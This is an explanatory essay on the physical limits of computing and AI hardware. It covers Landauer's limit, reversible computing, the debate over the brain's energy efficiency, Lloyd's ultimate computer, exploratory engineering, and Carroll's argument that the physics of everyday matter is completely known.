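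Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 AI chip, at 17.5 million billion 8-bit operations per second in training. At a power of roughly two kilowatts, that is close to 10^13 operations per joule. But it performs only 33 thousand billion operations per second on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for precise simulations, about 500 times fewer. Some of the past decade's progress in AI chips came from using less precise numbers, and with formats now down to four bits, that can't continue for much longer.

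Ten erasures per operation is a guess. Forethought counts 8 bits lost when an operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, plus a couple more for intermediate steps. An ordinary multiplier circuit erases many more, because it has 64 gates that each multiply one pair of bits, as well as dozens of small adders, and every gate overwrites its previous result. With 300 erasures per operation, the limit would drop to 10^18 operations per joule and the gap would shrink to five orders of magnitude. A better circuit could also use fewer than ten erasures, because a neural network reuses the same stored numbers and doesn't need to erase them each time. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the gap would still be enormous.

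A more practical difficulty is that computers use most of their energy to move data rather than to do arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), which covers the standard type of chip, puts one 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) and reading a single bit from main memory at about 5,000 femtojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Landauer's limit does not include this energy, since thermodynamics sets no minimum for moving a bit, but engineers would have to eliminate nearly all of it to get anywhere near the limit.

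Forethought's other two estimates are of how many chips people could run and how much better software could get. AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and the note supposes that their share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these increases give about five orders of magnitude. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so capturing the Sun's whole output would add another nine, for 14 in all. Even the figure for Earth is extreme, because 3,000 times present energy use is more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground.

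Forethought suggests that AI software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. It estimates that a person learns what they know in a lifetime with around 10^24 FLOP, and it expected training GPT-6, which did not then exist, to take 10^29. If the two computations are equally useful, the brain is five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds another four to ten for possible improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives studying and because evolution is a blind search that had to work with living cells. This gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

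This is the weakest of the three estimates. The human brain is decent evidence for the first five orders of magnitude, since it is a working example, but the rest is judgement. No law of physics determines how much computation it takes to learn something. Forethought's combined totals, 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun's energy, depend heavily on this estimate.

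### A limit that was tighter than expected

Mathematicians do not know how efficiently software can multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. This operation takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix reduces n³ to about n^2.81.

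Over the next half-century researchers lowered the exponent to 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because an algorithm has to produce all n² entries of the answer. The true value is 9/4, though many had expected it to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the AI-generated result. In October OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave a more elementary proof that constructs the algorithm explicitly. In November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better.

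For matrices with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 2 would suggest around 10^8 operations and an exponent of 9/4 around 10^9, so the hoped-for gain was too large by a factor of ten. That factor grows with matrix size. Maier notes that practical computing will not change, because the theorem describes how the work grows for very large matrices. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude do not depend on the theorem either, since most of them would have to come from learning with fewer operations in the first place. But before November, someone estimating the limits of software could reasonably have used an exponent of 2 and would have been too optimistic. New physics could not alter the theorem, although it could let each operation use fewer resources.

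### How reversible computing could pass Landauer's limit

Landauer recognized that only logical steps that lose information have to release kT ln 2 of heat. John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first electronic computers, had guessed that every step must. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because each output has only one possible input. AND does lose information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

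Instead of an AND gate, a computer can use a gate with three inputs and three outputs. The gate passes its first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and no information is lost because those two bits are still there. Lloyd explains that this gate alone is enough to perform any computation.

The machine fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would release as much heat as before. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. In his scheme, the computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value without erasing anything. In principle, the heat per operation can then be made arbitrarily low.

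Reversible computing also requires different electronics. An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a wire to voltage V and a 0 by discharging it. If the wire has capacitance C, each charge or discharge turns ½CV² of energy into heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, the heat is about (RC/t)CV², and the circuit can return the rest of the energy to the power supply. Running ten times slower cuts the heat from each step tenfold, so a reversible computer would need more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

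Engineers have only just begun to build chips that reuse energy. In Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire, energy flows back into the supply and out again, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. A factor of 1.41 saves 29% of the energy, which matches the figure of around 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. This saving is less than a sixth of an order of magnitude, and the chip still gives off far more heat than kT ln 2 per bit.

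In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who built reversible circuits at MIT in the 1990s, estimated that reversible computing had received only tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. He also expected overheads in some reversible designs to use up part of the energy savings. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, from the American national laboratory where researchers have studied such circuits, argues that computing will still need them once the easier gains in efficiency run out. Landauer's limit applies only to machines that erase information, so it is not the limit that known physics sets on computing as a whole.

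### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Whether reversible machines count mattered in a dispute about the efficiency of the human brain. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If each operation erases ten bits, the limit is about 3 × 10^-20 joules per operation. If the brain's synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells, carry out 10^15 operations per second, they need at least 0.00003 watts, while the brain uses about 20 watts.

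Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, disagreed with Yudkowsky in a post called *Brain Efficiency*. He concluded that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size, and that graphics chips are within one or two. If he is right, a machine that matches the brain will already include most of the possible hardware improvements, and an AI that redesigned its own chips would soon run out of them. If Yudkowsky is right, matching the brain still leaves room for two decades of progress at past rates, and an AI might make that progress much faster.

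Cannell's limits are higher than Landauer's for three reasons:

- **Reliability.** A switch that used only kT ln 2, or 0.018 electronvolts, would make constant mistakes because of random heat. He thinks a reliable one needs about one electronvolt.
- **Analogue signals.** A synapse adds up many charged particles where a digital circuit would use a few exact bits. Matching 8-bit precision in this way takes thousands of electronvolts.
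- **Wiring.** Sending a bit along a nerve fibre or a metal wire uses up to about one electronvolt for every nanometre.

A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that thermodynamics requires none of these energy losses. A reliable switch needs a lot of energy to hold its bit, but a circuit can recover nearly all of it afterwards. Digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue estimate. Information can also travel any distance without using energy, for example on a hard drive drifting through space. On Earth, light in a fibre or current in a superconductor loses very little energy on the way.

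Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which erase bits and send signals along ordinary wires, and agreed that he should say so. He still thinks the alternatives are too impractical to matter soon. This qualification resolves much of the disagreement. He may well be right about machines built like brains and present chips, but Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude are a reasonable estimate of the distance to Landauer's limit.

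Two physicists interviewed about the brain also thought it was far from that limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that nerves burn far more energy than the few bits in a signal to kick a leg would require. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert similarly says that a neuron uses elaborate machinery to send a single bit. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* supports Cannell on a narrower question, reporting that axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, may already be about as thin as physics allows. In a thinner axon, the random opening of a few molecular channels would set off false signals.

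Even if Cannell were right about everything, his argument would establish a limit on efficiency, not on size. A one-gigawatt power station could run 50 million machines that each used as much power as a brain. Running them faster would take more power, but not a prohibitive amount. By Cannell's own figures, an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than ours would use about 10 kilowatts, so the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would take about 100 kilowatts, as much as a few dozen electric kettles.

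### A one-kilogram computer at the limit

Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run, and how much information it could store, if the laws of physics were the only limits.

The maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer depends on its energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the original, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, however its designers divide the energy among its parts. If the whole kilogram counts as energy, E is 9 × 10^16 joules and the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

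A Rubin chip performs about 2 × 10^16 operations per second. Each operation is more complicated than flipping a bit, but even if each counts as a thousand flips, Lloyd's computer is 31 orders of magnitude faster.

Memory depends on the number of different states the matter can be in. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

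bits. For a kilogram in a litre, that is about 10^42. Known kinds of matter would not get near it. Lloyd estimated that a litre of pure radiation with the same energy could store 2 × 10^31 bits, which is the highest figure in the table. Undiscovered particles would make surprisingly little difference to this estimate: ten thousand times as many kinds of light particle would raise it only tenfold. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold just 4 × 10^16 bits, about as much as a few thousand memory cards.

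Nobody knows how to build such a machine. All its matter would have to turn into radiation at over 500 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Something would have to contain this radiation and steer every particle in it through the right sequence of states. Correcting an error would also erase a bit, which releases heat that can escape only through the computer's surface. To avoid overheating, the computer would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would take in and give out 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

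Lloyd also considered a milder version, in which each nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit and the whole computer could perform around 10^40 operations per second. Small quantum computers already store bits on single atoms, which is a starting point, but reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 per second would take thousands of years. If the known laws are right, no machine can exceed Lloyd's maximum, but that maximum is very weak evidence that any machine could come close to it.

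### Showing that a machine is possible before anyone can build it

Exploratory engineering uses known physical laws to design things that nobody can yet make, in order to put a lower bound on what technology could achieve. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, defends the practice by citing two successes.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space. A rocket of mass m that throws a small mass dm backwards at speed u gains speed u dm/m. Adding up these gains as the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives the rocket equation:

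v = u ln(m₀/m₁).

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen in oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the ratio of the rocket's initial mass to its final mass, m₀/m₁, has to be about 12, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the burn. Such a rocket is eleven-twelfths propellant. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at around 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would have to be over 70,000. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not, and 41 years later a German V-2 burning alcohol and liquid oxygen reached space. He was right about gunpowder, but his calculation could not rule out solid fuels that chemists had not yet invented. In 1961 an American rocket that used only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit.

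The same equation shows that the speed of light is a poor guide to what rockets can do. For a hydrogen and oxygen rocket to reach a tenth of that speed, the ratio would need nearly 2,900 digits, which would take far more matter than the roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter in the observable universe. If the rocket ran on fusion instead, with all the fuel fusing and all the energy going into the exhaust, the ratio would be about three and a half. Nobody has built a fusion rocket, but the calculation shows that one is worth trying to build.

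In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite. The further out a satellite is, the longer it takes to orbit, and at about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre it takes one day. A satellite at that distance above the equator appears motionless from the ground, and three of them can relay signals to nearly the whole world. The first satellite in such an orbit was launched 19 years later. Clarke had the orbit right but imagined large crewed stations, because with 1945 technology somebody would have had to replace burnt-out valves.

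If the calculations behind a design like these are correct and complete, known physics allows at least that level of performance. The design doesn't show what the machine will cost, when anyone will build it, or whether something better is possible. In both examples the inventor got many of the details wrong, although the physics was right.

Two successes are also not much of a record. Epoch AI admits that it selected them to make its point, and that the full list of attempts might look much worse. Failures are easy to forget because nothing came of them. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would collect the thin hydrogen between the stars and use it as fusion fuel, so that it would never run out. Later studies found that ordinary hydrogen fuses far too slowly for such an engine, and that the drag from most scoop designs would exceed the engine's thrust. The laws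 Bussard relied on were correct, but he had left out some of their consequences.

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about molecular machines. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler designed gears, bearings and mechanical computers a few millionths of a millimetre across, and tiny arms that would build objects by pressing reactive molecules into place one at a time. He calculated that a factory full of these machines could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Many arguments about superintelligence assume that machines like these are possible.

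The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that machines with molecule-sized arms could not build things atom by atom. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so the reaction site would not have room for all the arms needed, and the atoms would stick to the arms instead of going where they should. Eric Drexler, who had proposed molecular assemblers, replied that he had never suggested controlling every atom separately, and that living cells already do something similar to what he proposed, since ribosomes assemble proteins piece by piece from instructions. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water and can make only what chemistry in water can make, which does not include steel or silicon chips.

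Smalley's objections do not show that chemistry forbids Drexler's machines, and ribosomes are good evidence against the broadest version of those objections. But Drexler's calculations cover the finished machines much better than the steps towards making them. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended experiments. The few experiments so far include one from 2003, in which a team in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place.

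## Why physicists think the laws of everyday matter are already known

A limit calculated from known laws, such as Landauer's, is only as reliable as those laws. Carroll argues that physicists already have the complete set of laws for ordinary matter.

The argument covers what he calls the everyday-life regime, which includes whatever people ordinarily encounter and the processes that explain it, such as the nuclear reactions behind sunlight. It excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe. He sets a generous limit of 10^9 electronvolts for each interaction between particles. Fusing two heavy hydrogen nuclei releases only about 18 million electronvolts, so the regime includes hydrogen bombs, though it excludes the Large Hadron Collider. Only the energy per particle matters, not the total. Each proton in a speeding bullet, for example, carries about 0.01 electronvolts of the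 bullet's energy of motion.

In quantum field theory, each kind of particle is a ripple in a field that fills space. Electrons are ripples in one field, and particles of light are ripples in another. With that in mind, the argument has six steps:

1. Whatever laws underlie everyday life, they take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment so far in the everyday-life regime.
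3. There are only two ways to change such a theory: alter how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
4. An alteration big enough to matter would grossly violate what effective field theory leads physicists to expect, and experiments also limit it.
5. Experiments show that any new field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So there is good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

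The conclusion has limits. Knowing how atoms behave does not explain psychology or economics. Particle physics is unfinished, as dark matter alone shows, and Carroll takes no position on how far off a final theory is or whether it will involve fields. He gives reasons for his conclusion but says that no proof is available.

What counts as "everyday" can also change. A reader of Carroll's blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* objected that everyday life might one day include devices that link exotic physics to the familiar kind. The objection is fair, because the argument doesn't cover machines that create conditions outside the regime or make particles that are absent from it.

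An earlier post, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010), says that one visible, everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the known laws would refute the claim. A critic in 1900 could easily have named one, such as the solidity of tables. Physicists of the time, according to Wilczek's *Future Summary* (2001), could predict how a given piece of matter would move but could not explain why there are substances with fixed properties at all. According to *Physics in 100 Years*, physicists have now tested the Core Theory far more accurately, and in far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

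### Effective field theory

To predict how two electrons scatter off each other, physicists add up all the ways they could exchange other particles. Some of these involve loops of *virtual* particles, which appear only briefly during the collision and can have any energy. The sum therefore includes energies at which nobody knows the laws, and often comes out infinite.

Kenneth Wilson worked out the modern way of handling this in the early 1970s. Physicists choose an energy Λ, the *cutoff*, and count only virtual particles below it. To make up for everything above Λ, they add extra terms to the equations. Moving the cutoff changes the numbers in front of these terms, but the changes cancel out in any prediction about particles well below Λ. Physicists can therefore make these predictions without knowing what happens above the cutoff.

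Carroll puts Λ at 10^11 electronvolts for the Core Theory. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider collide with about a hundred times that energy, but the many particles inside each proton share it, so 10^11 is a safer estimate of the energies physicists have explored.

Why the extra terms are small is easiest to see with a single undiscovered particle. Suppose it has mass M, written as an energy, and two electrons exchange it at an energy E well below M. The strength of the effect is proportional to

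g² / (M² − E²) = (g²/M²)(1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …),

where g measures how strongly the particle interacts with electrons. Exchanging a photon, which has no mass, gives e²/E² instead (ignoring the sign), where e measures the strength of electromagnetism. If g and e are similar, the new particle's effect is smaller than the photon's by a factor of about (E/M)². The heavier the particle, the less anyone can notice it at low energy.

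The same thing happens if the unknown physics is not a particle, because the units allow little else. Take a simple field φ, measured in units of energy. The part of the equations that gives its potential energy must have units of energy to the fourth power, so it has to look like

½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + c₅φ⁵/Λ + c₆φ⁶/Λ² + …,

where m is the mass of the field's particle and the c's are plain numbers. There are infinitely many terms, but only a few matter. At energy E, each φ counts for roughly E, so the φ⁶ term is about (E/Λ)² times the φ⁴ term, and later ones are smaller still. The Core Theory already includes every term that does not shrink in this way and that fits its symmetries.

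For a chemical process at 10 electronvolts, with Λ at 10^11 electronvolts, E/Λ is 10^-10, and a term suppressed by the square of that ratio contributes about 10^-20 of the total. This is too small for even the best atomic clocks to detect, since they are accurate to a little under one part in 10^18. The contribution grows with energy, to about 10^-8 for a nuclear reaction at 10^7 electronvolts and about 10^-4 at the top of the everyday-life regime. Unknown physics might therefore slightly change the results of nuclear reactions, but a correction of one part in a hundred million would be too small to improve a reactor.

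Newton's law of gravity came with no estimate like this, because its only constant, G, does not by itself give a speed, distance or energy at which the law should fail. Einstein's corrections have a relative size of about GM/(rc²), which depends on the speed of light, c, a constant that does not appear in Newton's theory. For Mercury, the corrections amount to about three parts in a hundred million. Astronomers discovered the resulting drift in Mercury's orbit by observing the planet.

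The first step of the argument, that the laws take the form of a quantum field theory, rests on what the physicist Steven Weinberg called a "folk theorem". According to this theorem, a theory should look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, contains particles at those energies, and does not let experiments far apart affect each other. This should hold even if space is really made of tiny strings or separate points. Nobody has proved the theorem rigorously, and the explicit arguments for it work only when fields are weak, which excludes black holes.

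### When a small term could still matter

The estimate of 10^-20 assumes that numbers such as c₆ are roughly one, an assumption physicists call *naturalness*. It holds in cases where they know the full theory and can calculate the numbers, but it has failed badly at least once. If naturalness held for the series' constant term, the energy of empty space, that term would be around Λ⁴, but measurements of the universe's expansion give a value more than 50 orders of magnitude smaller.

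This failure damages the argument less than it might seem to. The energy of empty space is far smaller than expected, whereas a suppressed term would have to be about 10^20 times larger than expected for its effects to be comparable to those of ordinary chemistry. An electron term with such a large coefficient would have overwhelmed everything else in particle accelerators, because the suppression disappears at energies close to Λ.

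A better objection is that a tiny term can matter if no larger term has the same effect. The weak nuclear force is an example. It comes from exchanging W and Z particles, and the W has a mass of about 8 × 10^10 electronvolts. In a radioactive decay that releases a million electronvolts, the suppression factor is around 10^-10. Yet the weak force turns carbon-14 into nitrogen, and in the first step of fusion in the Sun it turns a proton into a neutron, which neither electromagnetism nor the strong force can do.

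So the 10^-20 figure limits corrections to things that already happen. It does not by itself rule out a slow process that the Core Theory forbids, such as proton decay, so physicists have to test for those with experiments. Physicists in Japan have watched a tank holding 50,000 tonnes of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, which puts the average lifetime for the most-studied type of decay above 10^34 years.

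### Limits on new particles and forces

A new particle that affected everyday objects would have to interact with them much more than neutrinos do. Tens of billions of neutrinos from the Sun pass through each square centimetre of a person every second, and only about one interacts with an atom in the body in a lifetime. The new particle would also have to be electrically neutral and unaffected by the strong force, or physicists would have noticed it long ago.

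*Crossing symmetry* makes such a particle hard to overlook. The particle, X, might scatter off electrons by exchanging another particle, Y. In quantum field theory, the formula for this process also describes one in which an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, turn into a Y, which then becomes an X and an anti-X. Colliding electrons with positrons at high enough energy can therefore produce any particle that interacts with electrons.

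The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN until 2000, made millions of Z particles in this way. A Z decays almost at once. The more kinds of particle it can decay into, the shorter its life and the wider the range of collision energies at which it appears. Physicists measured this width, subtracted the share due to decays they could see, and divided the rest by the width that one kind of neutrino should add. The result was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, close to the three known kinds. A later correction to the collision rate moved it to 2.9963 ± 0.0074.

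Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10^10 electronvolts, half the mass of a Z, interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. The LEP count covers only particles that a Z can decay into. Physicists have looked for others in collisions that produced a photon and nothing else visible, since unseen particles would carry away energy. Carroll also considers whether X could interact strongly with electrons by exchanging many Y's at once. Y would then have to be very light, and would itself have added to the LEP count.

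Particles with masses above 10^11 electronvolts may be too heavy for accelerators to make, but they would also be scarce, because their combined mass can't exceed that of dark matter. This limits them to 3 × 10^11/m per litre in the Solar System, where m is the particle's mass in electronvolts. At a mass of 10^11 electronvolts, that is at most three per litre, compared with about 3 × 10^25 molecules in a litre of water.

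The other possibility is a field whose particles are too weakly interacting to detect one by one but add up to a noticeable force, as happens with gravity. Physicists call this a *fifth force*. They usually look for it as a change to the gravitational energy of two masses:

V(r) = −(G m₁m₂/r)(1 + α e^(−r/λ)).

Here α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity, and λ is its range, which is shorter for heavier particles. A range of 100 micrometres, about the width of a hair, corresponds to a particle mass of 0.002 electronvolts.

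The main instrument is a torsion balance, a small object hanging from a fine fibre that twists if anything pulls unevenly on the object. In one version, physicists rotate a disc with a pattern of holes beneath a similar disc on the fibre, and compare the twisting with what gravity alone would produce. They also try different materials, because a new force might, for example, act on neutrons but not on electrons. Carroll's summary of the limits, based on data collected in 2009, is roughly as follows.

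| Range of the new force | Strongest force that experiments allow |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | A thousandth of gravity |
| 100 micrometres | Equal to gravity |
| 1 micrometre | A billion times gravity, which is 10^-27 of electromagnetism |
| 10^-10 metres, the size of an atom | A millionth of electromagnetism |

Physicists at the University of Washington have since tightened the limit in the second row. In 2020 they reported that a new force as strong as gravity must have a range below 39 micrometres.

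The limits at short range are stricter than they look, because they are measured against gravity, which is extremely weak. Two people standing a metre apart attract each other with a force equal to the weight of a grain of sand. At a micrometre, even a force a billion times stronger than gravity would be lost among the stray electrical forces between atoms, which is also why experiments at that distance are so hard.

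### What the Core Theory leaves out

The Core Theory has no particle for dark matter and no explanation for dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In its original form it gives neutrinos no mass, although experiments show they have some. It also fails where gravity is very strong. Physicists agree that these gaps exist, but they disagree over several measurements from which they might learn more. They state the strength of evidence in standard deviations, or *sigma*. Chance alone produces a result at least three sigma from the expected value about once in 370 tries, and particle physicists normally want five sigma before they announce a discovery.

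In the standard picture, the density of dark energy never changes. In 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's measurements of 14 million galaxies, combined with data on supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, favoured a changing density at 4.2 sigma. Lahav and Shah report in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) that better calibration of the supernovae has since reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) finds the same range after regrouping the galaxies. According to Lahav and Shah, 3.2 sigma corresponds to odds of only about five to one.

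The best-fitting version also requires the density of dark energy to have risen for billions of years as space expanded, which the simplest theories do not allow, and then to have fallen. A constant density, however, creates a problem with neutrinos. Laboratory experiments show that the three kinds have a combined mass of at least 0.058 electronvolts, but if dark energy is constant, the astronomical data imply a total below 0.048. Lahav and Shah give the verdict "Not Proven", a term from Scottish law.

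More data arrived in the autumn of 2026. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a catalogue that adds to the evidence that dark energy is changing. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also do not quite fit the standard picture. The anomaly may well be real, but a cubic kilometre of space contains only about half a joule of dark energy, and a change in that amount over billions of years would make no difference to a chemist or an engineer.

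The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment looks for dark matter in ten tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. In September 2026 the team announced a single event that known sources can hardly explain, in which a xenon nucleus recoiled with 248,000 electronvolts of energy. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) calls it the experiment's most compelling hint so far, but says the team does not claim a discovery. *Interpreting the High-Recoil LUX-ZEPLIN Event with Bino-/Singlino-like and Higgsino Dark Matter* (2026) gives the significance as 3.4 sigma, or 2.6 after allowing for how many kinds of signal the team had looked for. The search was equivalent to watching 2.84 tonnes of xenon for a year, so even if the event was dark matter, at that rate a person's weight in xenon would undergo one such collision every forty years.

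Effective field theory may explain why neutrino masses are so small. The first suppressed term in the Core Theory, which is divided by a single power of Λ, would give neutrinos a mass. If this term is the source of their mass and its coefficient is about one, a mass of 0.05 electronvolts implies new physics at around 10^24 electronvolts, far beyond the reach of any accelerator. Nobody knows whether this explanation is right, but neutrinos pass through ordinary matter in much the same way whether their mass is 0.05 electronvolts or zero.

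**Strong gravity.** General relativity and quantum theory conflict inside black holes and at the start of the universe, where GM/(rc²) approaches one. At Earth's surface, this ratio is less than a billionth.

For two decades, the muon's magnetism was the most promising sign of new particles. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron that lasts about two millionths of a second and acts as a tiny magnet. Virtual particles of every kind, including any undiscovered ones, slightly alter the magnet's strength. In most theories, a new particle of mass M contributes in proportion to (m/M)², where m is the mass of the muon or electron. That makes the muon about 43,000 times more sensitive than the electron, as Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*.

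An experiment at Brookhaven, in New York state, measured the muon's magnetic moment and found a value about 3.5 sigma away from the Standard Model's prediction. A more precise experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, confirmed the measurement. The prediction then changed because theorists revised its hardest part, the effect of virtual particles made of quarks. In 2020 they estimated this effect from collisions of electrons and positrons, and got 6,931 in units of 10^-11. By 2025 they could calculate it from the Standard Model itself with supercomputers, and got 7,132, according to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026).

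*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) used the larger figure in its consensus prediction, which puts the extra magnetism at 0.00116592033. Fermilab's final result brought the world average of the measurements to 0.00116592072, about 0.6 sigma above that prediction. Against the 2020 prediction, the gap would have been nearly six sigma.

The question is not fully settled, because the collision data still disagree with the supercomputer calculations and with each other. Aguillard and colleagues want these disagreements resolved before anyone treats the comparison as firm. Jegerlehner (2026), in *Lepton Magnetic Moments*, argues that a missing correction to the collision data accounts for most of the disagreement. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) uses those data only at low energies, where they agree,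 and gets a result 0.5 sigma from experiment. Most likely, physicists had the right laws for twenty years but had miscalculated one of their consequences. If the gap had been real, it would have changed the muon's magnetism by less than three parts in a billion, and ordinary matter contains no muons.

Other sensitive tests have also favoured the Standard Model, including a November 2026 test of a rare B-meson decay, described in *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay* (Feldman, 2026). Heavy new particles could change how often this decay happens, so measuring its rate limits what properties those particles could have.

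### Where the argument could fail

Carroll lists three loopholes, all outside effective field theory. One is a force that depends on how particles are arranged. In a local theory, the field around an object is the sum of the fields from its parts, so electrons, protons and neutrons exert forces in the same way in a brain as in a cantaloupe. A non-local force could act in the brain but not in the cantaloupe. He knows of no careful search for such a force and sees little reason to expect that it exists. Still, accelerators collide a few particles at a time, and physicists rely on locality to apply the results to the roughly 10^25 atoms in a large object.

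Another loophole is that the outcomes of quantum measurements might not be random. Quantum theory gives only the probability of each outcome, and physicists assume that chance determines which one occurs. If the outcomes followed some hidden pattern, events could differ from what the Core Theory predicts without any new particle. Some philosophers and physicists have explored this as a way to explain consciousness. Carroll's remaining loophole is that the world might not be entirely physical, and a non-physical cause might move atoms. Anyone who proposes that has to say how the equations change and what happens to the conservation of energy.

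Critics challenge this claim most strongly on consciousness. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, points out that there is almost no direct evidence either way on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He is right that nobody has tracked the particles in a living brain and checked them against the equations. Carroll had already argued in a 2010 post that nobody has seen a brain do anything that conflicts with known physics, and that a complicated object is bound to be hard to understand. Carroll's view seems more likely to be correct, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about which explanation is simpler, since nobody has done the decisive experiment.

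A reader of *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* made a similar objection about biology. Physicists who had never discovered quantum mechanics, the reader argued, could study photosynthesis for years, attribute every puzzle to complexity, and never suspect that a law was missing. This might well happen if they studied only leaves. But a hot gas also contains electrons, and quantum effects are obvious in the colours of its light. Physicists who studied simpler settings too would miss a law only if it had no effect there, which is again the case of the non-local force.

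Philosophers have asked whether effective field theory also helps answer the pessimistic induction. Porter Williams and James Fraser argue that it answers Kyle Stanford's complaint about hindsight, because realists can use it to choose in advance which parts of a theory to believe. In their view, realists should believe only the parts that stay the same when physicists vary their assumptions about the unknown high-energy physics, because those parts are likely to survive.

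Laura Ruetsche objects that physicists vary the unknown physics only within a limited family of theories. They can show that a result holds for every quantum field theory of a certain type, but the true successor may lie outside that family, and they can't test the result against theories nobody has thought of. Sébastien Rivat finds the same kind of built-in limits in effective theories elsewhere in physics. He argues that realists still have trouble saying what a quantum field is, because the usual descriptions define it at arbitrarily small distances, where the theory no longer applies.

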